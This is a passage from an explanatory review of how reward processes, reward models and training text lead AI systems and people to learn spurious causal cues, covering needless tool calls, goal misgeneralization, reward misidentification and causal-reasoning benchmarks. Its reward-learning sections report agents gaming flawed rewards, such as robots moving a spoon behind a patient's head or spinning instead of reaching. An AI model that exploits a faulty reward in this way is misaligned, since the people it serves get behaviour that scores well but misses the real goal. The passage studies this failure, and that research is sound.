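The shortcut seems to depend on both the reward process and associations that the model probably learned from human text. The reward process forms the shortcut, since the original model didn't respond to the tags, and the associations influence which shortcuts form easily. Nobody taught the model to search the web when a sum is labelled "WEB_INDEX", so the error isn't inherited in the usual sense, but it might not have developed in a model that had never read about web indexes.

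The instruction on how to mark the final answer fits this account less well, because it doesn't mention searching yet produced the largest increase on DeepMath. Yang and colleagues reply that this format is common in systems that look up information. The instruction was also longer than the tags and came after the question, and either difference could have made it more influential. Each condition had only one training run, and in the maze experiments a different random seed was enough to change the cue. Repeating the runs with a tag made of random letters would show how much of the effect depends on meaning.

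A change to the reward removed the shortcut. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary for answering the question, and the total reward became

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

A correct answer with two needless searches therefore earned nothing. After training with this reward, none of the three texts raised the search rate by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy in mathematics didn't fall. However, the paper reports the effect of the penalty only for mathematical questions, where searching is useless. A model that had stopped searching altogether would have produced the same result, so without the search rate on factual questions, the paper can't show that the model had learned when to search.

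### Pairs that seem to belong together

People also connect things more readily when their meanings fit. In 1967, Loren and Jean Chapman studied a test in which patients draw a person and a clinician interprets the drawing. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2021), in *Illusory Correlation*, report that 91% of the clinicians took unusual eyes as a sign of suspiciousness and 82% took a large head as a sign of intelligence, although earlier studies had found no such connections. The Chapmans then showed students drawings paired at random with symptoms, and the students reported the same connections as the clinicians.

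Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. Training doesn't necessarily protect people from it. In a 1976 study of a personality questionnaire, undergraduates saw a connection between a scale and six of ten unrelated behaviours. Graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine of the ten.

The resemblance to the language model is an interpretation that neither Yang and colleagues nor the Chapmans tested. In both cases, the learner's existing associations influenced which connections it picked up from new evidence. But the students saw connections where there were none, whereas the model learned one that was perfect in its training data. In the run closest to the Chapmans' random pairs, half the questions with the answer-format instruction were factual and half were mathematical. The instruction raised needless searches there by only 2.1 points on DeepMath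 and 0.7 on GSM8K, about as much as in the models trained without it, so at least in that run, the model didn't make the students' error.

King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, showed people handwriting samples paired with invented personality profiles, first at random and then with almost perfect correlations that either agreed or conflicted with what people expect. A language model could learn from the same pairs, which would allow a closer comparison. If people and the model both missed the correlations that conflicted with expectation, that would be better evidence of a shared error than the tags provide.

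### Rewards learned from comparisons

In the experiments so far, the reward itself was correct. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward, so developers train a reward model, a network that learns to score behaviour from examples of which of two attempts is better. In the standard method, the probability that attempt B beats attempt A is

P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

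where r is the score. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded preferences. An agent then learns to get the highest possible score.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a learned reward model's scores can depend on spurious cues even when the model predicts new preferences well. They trained reward models for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons each, then compared agents trained on those models with agents trained on the true reward.

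| Task | New preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is +10 when it is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when it is 10 cm behind the mouth, at the back of the head. The rules "a smaller distance is better" and "a smaller number is better" rank the attempts from the front identically. The reward model learned something close to the second rule, which scores moving the spoon behind the patient's head (−10) higher than feeding the patient (0).

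The robot that should have reached for a target folded its arm and spun instead, because fast movement had occurred slightly more often with high reward in the training data. In all three tasks, the agents had learned to do well by the reward model, which scored their bad behaviour higher than that of agents trained on the true reward. A small error in the scores became a large one because the agent searched for whatever scored highest, which led it to behaviour that the comparisons hadn't covered.

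Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds greatly helped the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose main error involved the position of the spoon, a feature that does matter. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, a real cause of reward, the feeding robot's success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. An agent with the same limited observations but the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time.

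Tien and colleagues calculated the preferences from the true reward instead of asking people, so the reward models can't have inherited these errors from human raters. The errors came from gaps in the data and from how the networks generalized across those gaps. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes "reward confusion" as causal confusion that occurs during reward learning.

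Reward models for language can also inherit biases from the pretrained language models they are built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any preference training. These are differences in values rather than causal errors, but they make it more plausible that what a model has read can influence what it learns from a reward, as the experiment with the tags suggests.

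### Which kind of variety helps

A natural remedy is to train in more varied environments, but the variety has to separate the cue from the cause. The standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained on 100,000 automatically generated CoinRun levels. The levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent got a lot of practice at avoiding obstacles but no evidence about whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end.

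Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere. The same approach worked less well in a maze with cheese in the upper right corner, where the agents kept relying on the corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

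In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 mazes, and finding it is worth 1 point. An agent that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, and a perfect agent can average at most 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce either agent. In their experiments, ordinary random sampling of levels failed until exceptions made up about 10% of the levels in two games and 1% in a third.

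Their alternative is to select training levels by regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An agent that runs to the corner has no regret in the 990 ordinary mazes but a regret of up to 1 in the others, so training concentrates on those. The paper proves that if an agent's worst-case regret is at most slightly above the lowest achievable, its average score is close to the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. In practice, all the regret-based methods solved the cheese-in-the-corner maze when 1% of the levels were exceptions, and some needed fewer.

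Real training programs usually have to estimate the best possible score, and a bad estimate can make training less effective. In a game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than random sampling. It used the agent's own best result on each level as the estimate. The agent rarely did well on the levels that mattered, even by luck, so its regret there looked small. The methods also need some levels where the cue and the reward are separate. If the cheese is always in the corner, replaying old levels can't help, but randomly editing levels can if the edits sometimes move the cheese.

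The share of exceptions a learner needs before it drops a shortcut varies. In the tool experiment, the shortcut based on the answer-format instruction survived when 20% of the questions with that instruction were mathematical and disappeared at 30%. Each level had only one run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

All of this assumes the reward is correct in the exceptional cases. If the feeding robot trained in more varied rooms with the same faulty reward model, it would only get better at moving the spoon behind people's heads. To fix the reward model, the comparisons would have to include attempts where the spoon ended up there. Tien and colleagues suggest collecting new comparisons as the agent learns, so that they cover the behaviour it develops.

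## Taking what comes first for the cause

Word order can also become a spurious cue. Writers often mention a cause before its effect, as in "the storm cut off the power", but they can also reverse the order, as in "the power went out because of the storm". A reader who takes whatever comes first for the cause would conclude from the second sentence that the power cut caused the storm.

The post hoc fallacy, from the Latin for "after this, therefore because of this", is a similar-looking error based on the order of the events themselves. Someone takes a pill on Monday, feels better on Tuesday, and concludes that the pill worked. The two errors can lead to opposite conclusions. In "the power went out after the storm", the storm happened first but the power cut is mentioned first. Someone who relies on the order of events would conclude that the storm caused the power cut, while someone who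 relies on the order of mention would conclude that the power cut caused the storm.

### Time order in human judgment

Effects don't come before their causes, so time order can rule out causal graphs in which a later event causes an earlier one. Children learn this principle early. In *The temporal priority principle* (2013), Rankin and McCormack showed 100 children a box in which one ball rolled down a runway, a teddy bear popped up, and then a second ball rolled down another runway. Of the 50 four-year-olds, 41 chose the earlier ball as the cause in all four rounds, as did 22 of the 50 three-year-olds. If the children had been guessing, about three in each group would have done so. *One and Two Year Olds Grasp That Causes Must Precede Their Effects* (2023) reports that children understand the principle within their second year.

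Order can also be evidence for a cause. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *Time in Causal Structure Learning*, describe a learner who knows that the parts of a device always activate one another, but after varying delays. Suppose A activates, then B, then E. If the graph is a chain from A to B to E, no other order is possible. If A causes B and E separately, B can come before E, after it or at the same time. A learner who treats these three orders as equally likely, and both graphs as equally likely beforehand, should now give the chain a probability of

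1 / (1 + 1/3) = 75%.

So the learner has some reason to think that B causes E, since E could have come first if B didn't cause it. A recovery that follows a pill is much weaker evidence that the pill worked, because people take pills when they are ill and any recovery would come afterwards anyway.

People rely on the order of events even when better evidence contradicts it. Bramley and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by David Lagnado and Steven Sloman, in which participants watched a virus spread through a computer network several times and had to work out how the computers were connected. They preferred connections that matched the order in which the computers showed the infection, even when the pattern of infections pointed to different ones. According to *The order of things* (2014), time order can even outweigh the results of interventions. *Beyond covariation* (Lagnado, Waldmann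 and colleagues, 2007) suggests that people use cues such as order to form a causal graph, then check it against the data.

Beliefs about causes can also change the order in which people think events happened. In *Time Reordered*, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado showed people a clip in which an object started moving before its presumed cause did. Viewers put the events in causal order, and when asked which clip they had seen, they tended to choose one in which the presumed cause moved first.

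People don't always favour the earliest event, however. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) found that when two people do the same thing one after the other, observers tend to name the later person as the cause. The post hoc fallacy requires only that an event came before the effect, not that it came first.

### A hundred invented events

*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for both errors. A model asked about smoking and cancer could recall the answer, so the researchers invented 100 events with names like "event7" and connected them in a hidden causal graph. Causes always preceded their effects, but many unrelated events also had a fixed order.

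A program then generated 40,000 short texts about the order of events. In one version, the earlier event always came first in the sentence ("event7 preceded event28"). In another, the later event came first ("event28 followed event7"). Neither version mentioned causes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a 2023 model, separately on each version, meaning they continued its next-word training on these texts.

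In the test, X was always a direct cause of Y in the hidden graph, and the options were that X causes Y, that Y causes X, or that there is no causal relation. The researchers phrased each option in several ways, each ending with an event number, and measured the probability the model assigned to that number given the rest of the sentence. The option with the highest average probability counted as the model's choice. The table shows how often that choice was correct; random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

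| Order in the training texts | Correct option worded like "X causes Y" | Correct option worded like "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier event first ("X preceded Y") | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| Later event first ("Y followed X") | 0% | 100% |

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got the answer right only when the wording put the events in the same order as the training texts. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions had the same problem.

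Joshi and colleagues conclude that the models infer causes from the order of mention. But the table doesn't show that the models treat whatever comes first as the cause. A model that did so after reading "X preceded Y" should accept "Y is caused by X" as readily as "X causes Y", because the two mean the same thing. According to the paper, such a model would instead almost always choose "X is caused by Y", which makes the event mentioned first the effect. It seems to have learned that Y comes after X in a sentence, regardless of what the words between them mean.

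A control test supports this reading. When the researchers replaced the causal wordings with non-causal ones such as "X is related to Y", the results in the first row hardly changed (98.1% and 0.9%). The habit also depended on repetition. With an eighth of the training texts, the figures in that row were 52.8% and 35.2%, and the gap was larger for pairs that the texts mentioned more often.

### Learning forwards

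Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) says the experiment used made-up facts, such as Daphne Barrington being the director of "A Journey Through Time". Given the description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

Next-word training can explain this, because it works in only one direction. A model trained on the sentence "event7 preceded event28" practices producing 28 after 7, but not 7 after 28.

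Training models differently can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learned partly by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in other ways too, but a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's own score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which also greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

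Human text may also contribute to the habit of taking what comes first for the cause. In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues examined the Pile, a large public collection of text, because Llama 2's training data isn't available. They chose 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and lung cancer, and searched for documents where the two terms appear within 50 characters of each other. The cause came first 60.8% of the time. Order is therefore a fairly weak cue, and relying on it would give the wrong answer in about four cases out of ten. They also didn't take into account what was written about the two terms.

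Joshi and colleagues changed only the word order of the fine-tuning texts and showed that this order determined the model's answers. They didn't vary the pretraining text or the next-word objective, so their experiment can't measure how much either contributed. The results can be explained without the tendency in the Pile, because the model followed its training order just as closely when effects came first. Training a new network on the invented events alone would show whether the habit can develop without any human text. Even if human text does contribute, the habit needn't be an inherited error, because mentioning causes first isn't a mistake.

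### Stories told backwards

There is better evidence that models reading a story take the first event for the cause. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) generated about 2,500 stories from causal chains. In one chain, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. Some stories told the events in order, while others began with the last event and worked backwards but still stated every causal link.

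GPT-4o answered questions about the forward stories very well. It did worse on the backward ones, especially when they were long, and often named whichever event the story mentioned first as the cause. Neither chain of thought nor worked examples helped much. But when the model wrote out the whole causal graph and the researchers read the answers off it, the backward stories were no harder than the forward ones. The improvement disappeared when the model answered the questions itself using both the graph and the story.

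Models may do this because they expect writers to mention causes first, which they could learn from text. The reversal curse is a less likely explanation, because it affects facts learned in training and these stories were in the prompt.

People may not make the same error. Researchers who hadn't seen the graphs worked out the correct order of events in 98% of 100 sampled stories. However, they had co-written the paper, and they reconstructed whole chains, which GPT-4o could also do well. They didn't answer the quick questions about single pairs of events that caused the model trouble.

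Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, found a similar effect in shorter texts. Putting the effect before the cause made some models much worse at recognising causal relations, especially when the wording was indirect, such as "stem from". The paper argues that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes, because they break down the probability of a text by word order:

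P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1).

A causal graph, by contrast, relates each variable only to its direct causes. But as the paper acknowledges, the equation holds for any sequence of words, so it would also hold for text by someone who reasons perfectly about causes. Predicting words in order may make some causal relations harder to learn, but a model can still represent them, and the predictions can even help to find them. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) compares how well a model predicts the events in each direction. On artificial data, this comparison identified the causal direction with an average F1 score of 92% (F1 penalises both missed and false answers).

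Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, tested nine models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1. The models first generated causal chains about climate change, then answered questions about each link in two wordings, "Does X cause Y?" and "Is Y caused by X?". Two measures of disagreement between the answers to the two wordings ranged from 0.09 to 0.24, where 0 means the answers always matched. When the researchers swapped the cause and the effect, the measures rose to between 0.25 and 0.51.

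The researchers attribute this to reliance on word order, but uncertainty could also explain it. The models judged about half of the swapped pairs to be causal, and some of these relations do run both ways. Warming melts ice, for example, and the loss of ice adds to warming. An uncertain model might change its answer whenever the wording changes. If the models relied on word order, one wording should get more "yes" answers than the other, but the two measures show only how much the answers differed.

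### From "before" to "because"

The order habit weakened when Joshi and colleagues mixed both word orders in the training texts, even when only 10% of the sentences used the less common order. With the orders fully mixed, the model could also infer from X happening before Y that Y doesn't cause X. It was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

But the model also tended to conclude that X causes Y, which is the post hoc fallacy. It did so more often than the 33% expected from guessing among three options, and larger models did so even more often. That baseline is too low, because a model that correctly rules out "Y causes X" has only two options left and would choose "X causes Y" half the time by guessing. A further test is more convincing because it offered only two options, that X causes Y or that it doesn't. In that test, the smallest model chose "X causes Y" 71.3% of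 the time.

A general preference for positive statements probably doesn't explain this result. In the same test, a model trained on statements that Y wouldn't have happened without X chose "X causes Y" only 54.6% of the time, although those statements do imply a causal relation.

The conclusion "X causes Y" was true, since every test pair was a real cause and effect in the hidden graph. The mistake was to infer it from time order alone. The paper's method for generating the graph would typically produce 100 to 150 direct causal links among the 4,950 possible pairs of events, so an event that comes before another usually isn't its direct cause.

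The training texts contained no causal claims, so the inference from "before" to "causes" may have come from pretraining. People commit the post hoc fallacy in writing, and a model could inherit it from them. But people also seldom mention that one event preceded another unless the two are related. A model could therefore learn that "X happened before Y" hints that X caused Y, which is often a sensible way to read ordinary text. Larger models may have made the error more often because they had learned this convention better.

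Further fine-tuning removed the error. Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements about whether one event caused another, but only for some of the pairs. For the remaining pairs, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". This was more cautious, although these pairs were causally related too. The model may have learned that time order doesn't prove causation, or only that most events in this invented world are unrelated.

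More recent models still seem to infer causes from sequences of events, at least in some stories, as GPT-5.2 did in Mai and colleagues' story about the emails and the promotion. But models don't always choose the earliest event as the cause. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) used stories with two possible causes of a surprising outcome. Models, like people, chose the first cause more often when the verb described it as still going on (such as "was boiling") than when the verb described it as finished ("boiled"). When it was described as finished, models chose it less often than people did.

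Other tests show that models have trouble with causes over time, but not which error they make. In *TempoBench* (2025), DeepSeek R1 followed a system forwards step by step with 96.0% accuracy, but scored 32.1% when identifying which earlier inputs were necessary for an outcome. A model could score low either by committing the post hoc fallacy and naming too many inputs or by overlooking real causes. *From Document Layout to Causal Topology* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions with long delays between causes and effects. To separate the two errors, a test would need pairs of questions that differ only in the order of mention or only in the order of events.

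Some models ignore time order altogether. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose faults in cloud computing, has a separate category for supposed causes that came after their effects. In its example, a model attributes problems that began at 12:15 to a backup that started at 12:20. The viewers who reordered the moving objects also let a plausible cause override the actual order, but they were relying on memory, whereas the model had the times in writing.

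### Causes in headlines

News headlines are a more likely source of inherited error because they often present a correlation as a cause. All three models in the headline experiment described earlier made the same mistake, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet made it least often. Claude also exaggerated least in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), which used the same task.

The task may have encouraged exaggeration. Carro and colleagues prompted the models for "compelling" stories, although they also asked for honesty. Some of the research abstracts already contained causal language, which a model could have copied rather than learned from the press. So the researchers recorded which abstracts used such language and which warned that correlation does not imply causation.

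A model that writes a causal headline also may not make the same causal judgment elsewhere. Researchers could check by asking it for a neutral summary of the same abstract. If the causal claim disappeared, the model would be imitating headline style rather than misreading the research. To test whether it learned to exaggerate from the press, they could train two copies of a model on the same news stories, one with the original headlines and one with corrected ones, and compare how often each exaggerates.

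## Recalling causal facts instead of inferring them

Language models learn correct causal claims from text as well as exaggerated ones. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, found the exact words "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times in Dolma, the public text collection used to train the language model OLMo. OLMo can therefore answer a question about smoking by recalling what people wrote. An epidemiologist deriving the same claim from data has to show that smokers get lung cancer more often, then rule out other explanations, such as a gene that both encourages smoking and causes cancer.

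Recall isn't an error in itself. Most people also know that smoking causes cancer because somebody told them. But recall fails if the writers were wrong, if nobody has written about the relation, or if a question is about a situation where the usual answer doesn't hold. A learner that can infer causes has some chance of getting these cases right.

### The dispute over causal parrots

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did better than the best statistical methods on several public tests of causal discovery, the task of working out which variables cause which. The comparison was uneven because the statistical methods used tables of measurements, while the language models used the names of the variables. A language model can answer that altitude affects temperature from those two words alone, without any measurements. One of the tests was probably also in GPT-4's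 training data. Feng and colleagues note that when Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 part of a data table from that test, it reproduced 61% of the rest.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models recite causal knowledge without understanding it. A person can learn how altitude affects temperature by measuring the temperature at many altitudes and inferring the relation, or by reading about it in Wikipedia. According to Pearl's theory, observations alone can't settle a causal question without causal assumptions. The paper points out that a model that only predicts text can still learn the answers, because the text itself states causal facts and the model learns which words go together. It conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, its training text contained the fact.

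The researchers considered this nearly impossible to prove, and one of their results is hard to reconcile with a strict version of it. They asked models about short causal chains between imaginary things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 can't have read about Quabs unless the questions leaked into its training data, as the researchers suspect other questions in the paper did. It more likely learned from text how causal chains work and applied this to new names, as a person who learned the rule from a textbook would.

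In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Bauer and colleagues thought that models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like a group of experts from different fields, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

### How often the text makes a claim

Feng and colleagues could test the role of recall because the training texts of OLMo and BLOOM are public. They counted how often causal claims appear in these texts and asked the models about the same relations. Both models tended to be more accurate about relations that the texts mention more often. This correlation could be confounded, since well-known relations may also be easier for other reasons.

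The researchers also made up 100 causal relations between things like "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted the claims into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on the result. Its accuracy rose with the number of insertions. In another test, each correct claim appeared 1,000 times, and the researchers added up to 1,000 copies of the reversed claim. OLMo confirmed the correct claim less often as they added more reversed copies. Adding denials ("X does not cause Y") had a similar effect.

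This shows that how often a claim appears can change a model's answer, but the change wasn't necessarily a mistake. Since the relations were invented, OLMo had only the text to go by, and a person who heard two opposite claims equally often would also be unsure. The result would show an error only if the text had included better evidence for the less frequent claim, such as a description of an experiment, and OLMo had still chosen the more frequent one.

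In real text, false claims seem to be much rarer than true ones. Feng and colleagues counted exact wordings and found correct causal claims about 12 times as often as incorrect ones. "Lung cancer causes smoking" appears 99 times in the Dolma corpus, less than 1% as often as the correct version. The risk of a model learning a false claim is greater for popular misconceptions, which people may repeat more often than they correct. If a model learned one of these, it would inherit the error from people.

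However, models also adjust their answers to context instead of simply repeating the most common claim. Whether rain causes flooding in a city, for example, can depend on how heavy the rain is and how good the drains are. GPT-3.5 confirmed 65% of a set of causal relations when it had no further information, 86% when the prompt described a scenario that strengthened the relation, and 24% when the scenario weakened it.

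### Corr2Cause: what follows from correlations

Researchers can reduce the role of recall by removing the familiar content. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, did this with a test called Corr2Cause. Each question describes the correlations among two to six variables, which have letters for names, and specifies that there are no others. It then proposes a causal relation. The answer is "yes" only if that relation holds in every causal graph that fits the correlations. For example:

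*A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B. Does A directly cause C?*

A and B would correlate if C caused both of them, or if C were the middle of a chain from A to B or from B to A. Only a collider, in which A and B each cause C, leaves A and B independent.

In a simpler question, A and B are the only variables, and they are correlated. It doesn't follow that A causes B, because B might cause A. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 turn this question into a story, it wrote about ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance, and explained that hot weather could increase both. Its verdict was right, but its reason relied on a third variable, which the question rules out. GPT-4 seems to have recalled the usual explanation instead of using the premises. People can do this too, as the researchers give the same explanation when they discuss the example.

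Only about 15% of the correct answers in the test are "yes", so a model could score 85% by always answering "no". The researchers therefore mainly used the F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2023, GPT-4 scored barely higher than a program that always answers "yes". Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, found much better results with two reasoning models:

| Who answered | F1 | Accuracy |
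|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 | 62.8% |
| Always "yes" | 26.4 | 15.2% |
| GPT-4 | 29.1 | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 | 86.0% |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 79.8 | 93.3% |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 83.8 | 95.3% |

The reasoning models' prompts described a standard algorithm for this kind of problem. In the four-prompt version, the model first identified which variables are directly connected, then found the colliders, then the directions of other arrows, and finally checked the proposed relation. Following these steps is still inference from the premises. But GPT-4 was given only a plain question, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the instructions. Giving GPT-4 the same prompts would separate the two effects.

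Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned older models on about 206,000 examples. The largest version of GPT-3 then scored 85.5, but its score fell to 47.0 when the researchers reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. The best model, a version of the smaller language model RoBERTa, fell from 94.7 to 67.9 with the new letters and to 55.5 with reworded questions. Some phrases in the training examples, such as "a cause for", appeared more often with one answer than the other, and the models had apparently learned these spurious cues. A program generated the questions, so they contained no human causal errors for the models to inherit.

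### CLadder: effects and counterfactuals from numbers

CLadder, another test from 2023, adds numbers. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains, each question starts from a causal graph and a query. A program computes the answer, and a template turns the problem into English. The following question has this form, with made-up content:

*Exercise affects mood, and no other factor affects both. Without exercise, the probability of a good mood is 40%. With exercise, it is 55%. Will exercising increase the chance of a good mood?*

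The answer is yes, because without a confounder P(good mood | do(exercise)) equals P(good mood | exercise), so exercise raises the probability of a good mood by 15 percentage points. If there were a confounder, such as severity in the pill example, we would have to compare cases where the confounder is the same and average the results. Other questions are counterfactual, which means they are about what would have happened otherwise. For example, if an alarm rings whenever there is a burglar or an earthquake, and both occurred, would it have rung without the burglar? It would, because of the earthquake. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), some CLadder questions contradict what people know about the world and others use random variables, to make memory less useful.

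*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% and GPT-4 scored 62.0% in the original study, where guessing would give 50%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues used the CLadder program to generate 9,866 questions for newer models. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 scored 91.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5% and GPT-5.5 94.7%.

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. A model can answer many questions about effects correctly by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even if the question contains seven numbers. A simple statistical program that used only such surface features scored 87% after training on CLadder questions. CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned similar shortcuts from it. When the researchers deleted the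 causal graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted numbers needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Somebody who read the exercise question without its first sentence would probably still answer "yes" by assuming there was no confounder. According to the paper's appendix, the graph alone also determines the answer to some questions, so a model could reason correctly about those without any numbers.

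The paper also reports results on CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning. The commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing, so their success on CLadder evidently didn't carry over. These scores also count against the explanation that the models had learned CLadder's shortcuts. The simple program scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and small models that Clarke and colleagues had fine-tuned on CLadder scored 59% to 72%. If the commercial models had learned the same shortcuts, they should have done better than chance too. Reading their reasoning on CounterBench might show whether they made mistakes or interpreted the questions differently from the people who wrote them.

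CLadder tests only part of causal inference. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that its questions supply both the graph and the numbers, which somebody has to find in practice. *CausalDS* (2026) tests models as data analysts. Ten of its twelve models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable, passed all 28 prediction and association tasks. These tasks require measuring how variables go together, which is easier than working out what an intervention would do.

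### Believable conclusions

People also mix what they know into problems that they should solve from the premises. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give two arguments of the same form:

- Every student reads. Some readers write essays. So some students write essays.
- Every student reads. Some readers are professors. So some students are professors.

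Neither conclusion follows, since the readers who write essays or teach might not be students. But people accept the first argument much more often, because its conclusion is believable. In an earlier experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

Lampinen and colleagues tested people and several language models of the time, including GPT-3.5, on new arguments of this kind. Both were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. The same arguments were also difficult for both, even after the researchers accounted for believability. In a simpler task, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", both were usually right, and believability made no clear difference to accuracy.

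The third task was Peter Wason's card problem. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over the D and the 7, but people often choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do better when the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16" and the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21. The models generally did better than people on this task, and the realistic version helped them more.

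These are tests of logic, so they can't show directly that beliefs affect causal inference in the same way. The shared effect also needn't be inherited. Believable conclusions are usually true, so a learner that relies on believability will often be right in daily life, whether it learned from text or experience. But it will make mistakes when an experimenter asks only whether a conclusion follows from the premises.

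At least one newer model doesn't show the effect on CLadder. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 95.2% on questions that contradict common sense and 94.2% on the set labelled easy. But Clarke and colleagues found that small changes in wording could greatly change GPT-5.2's accuracy, apparently without reasoning switched on. It answered one question correctly every time, but when they changed "hard-working" to "working", its accuracy fell to about 0%. It answered a nearly identical question with different variable names correctly only 8% of the time. The study didn't test people, but a person who can solve the original question is unlikely to fail after that one-word change.

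The models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause had a similar weakness when a variable called A was renamed Z. People find problems with letters harder than problems about familiar topics such as beer, but they have no obvious reason to find Z harder than A. Sensitivity to names therefore seems distinct from human errors, at least when the names carry no useful meaning.

### What chain of thought changes

A chain of thought should help most when a problem has several steps that a model can write down. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites Sprague and colleagues' finding that the gains are concentrated in mathematical and symbolic tasks and are small or absent in most others. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar difference within a law school admission test, where extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading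 comprehension.

The CLadder results allow a comparison within causal reasoning. Each cell gives a model's accuracy without and with reasoning:

| Type of question | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of an event | 74.9% / 99.1% | 82.8% / 98.9% | 90.2% / 98.8% |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 62.2% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 94.0% | 72.2% / 93.4% |
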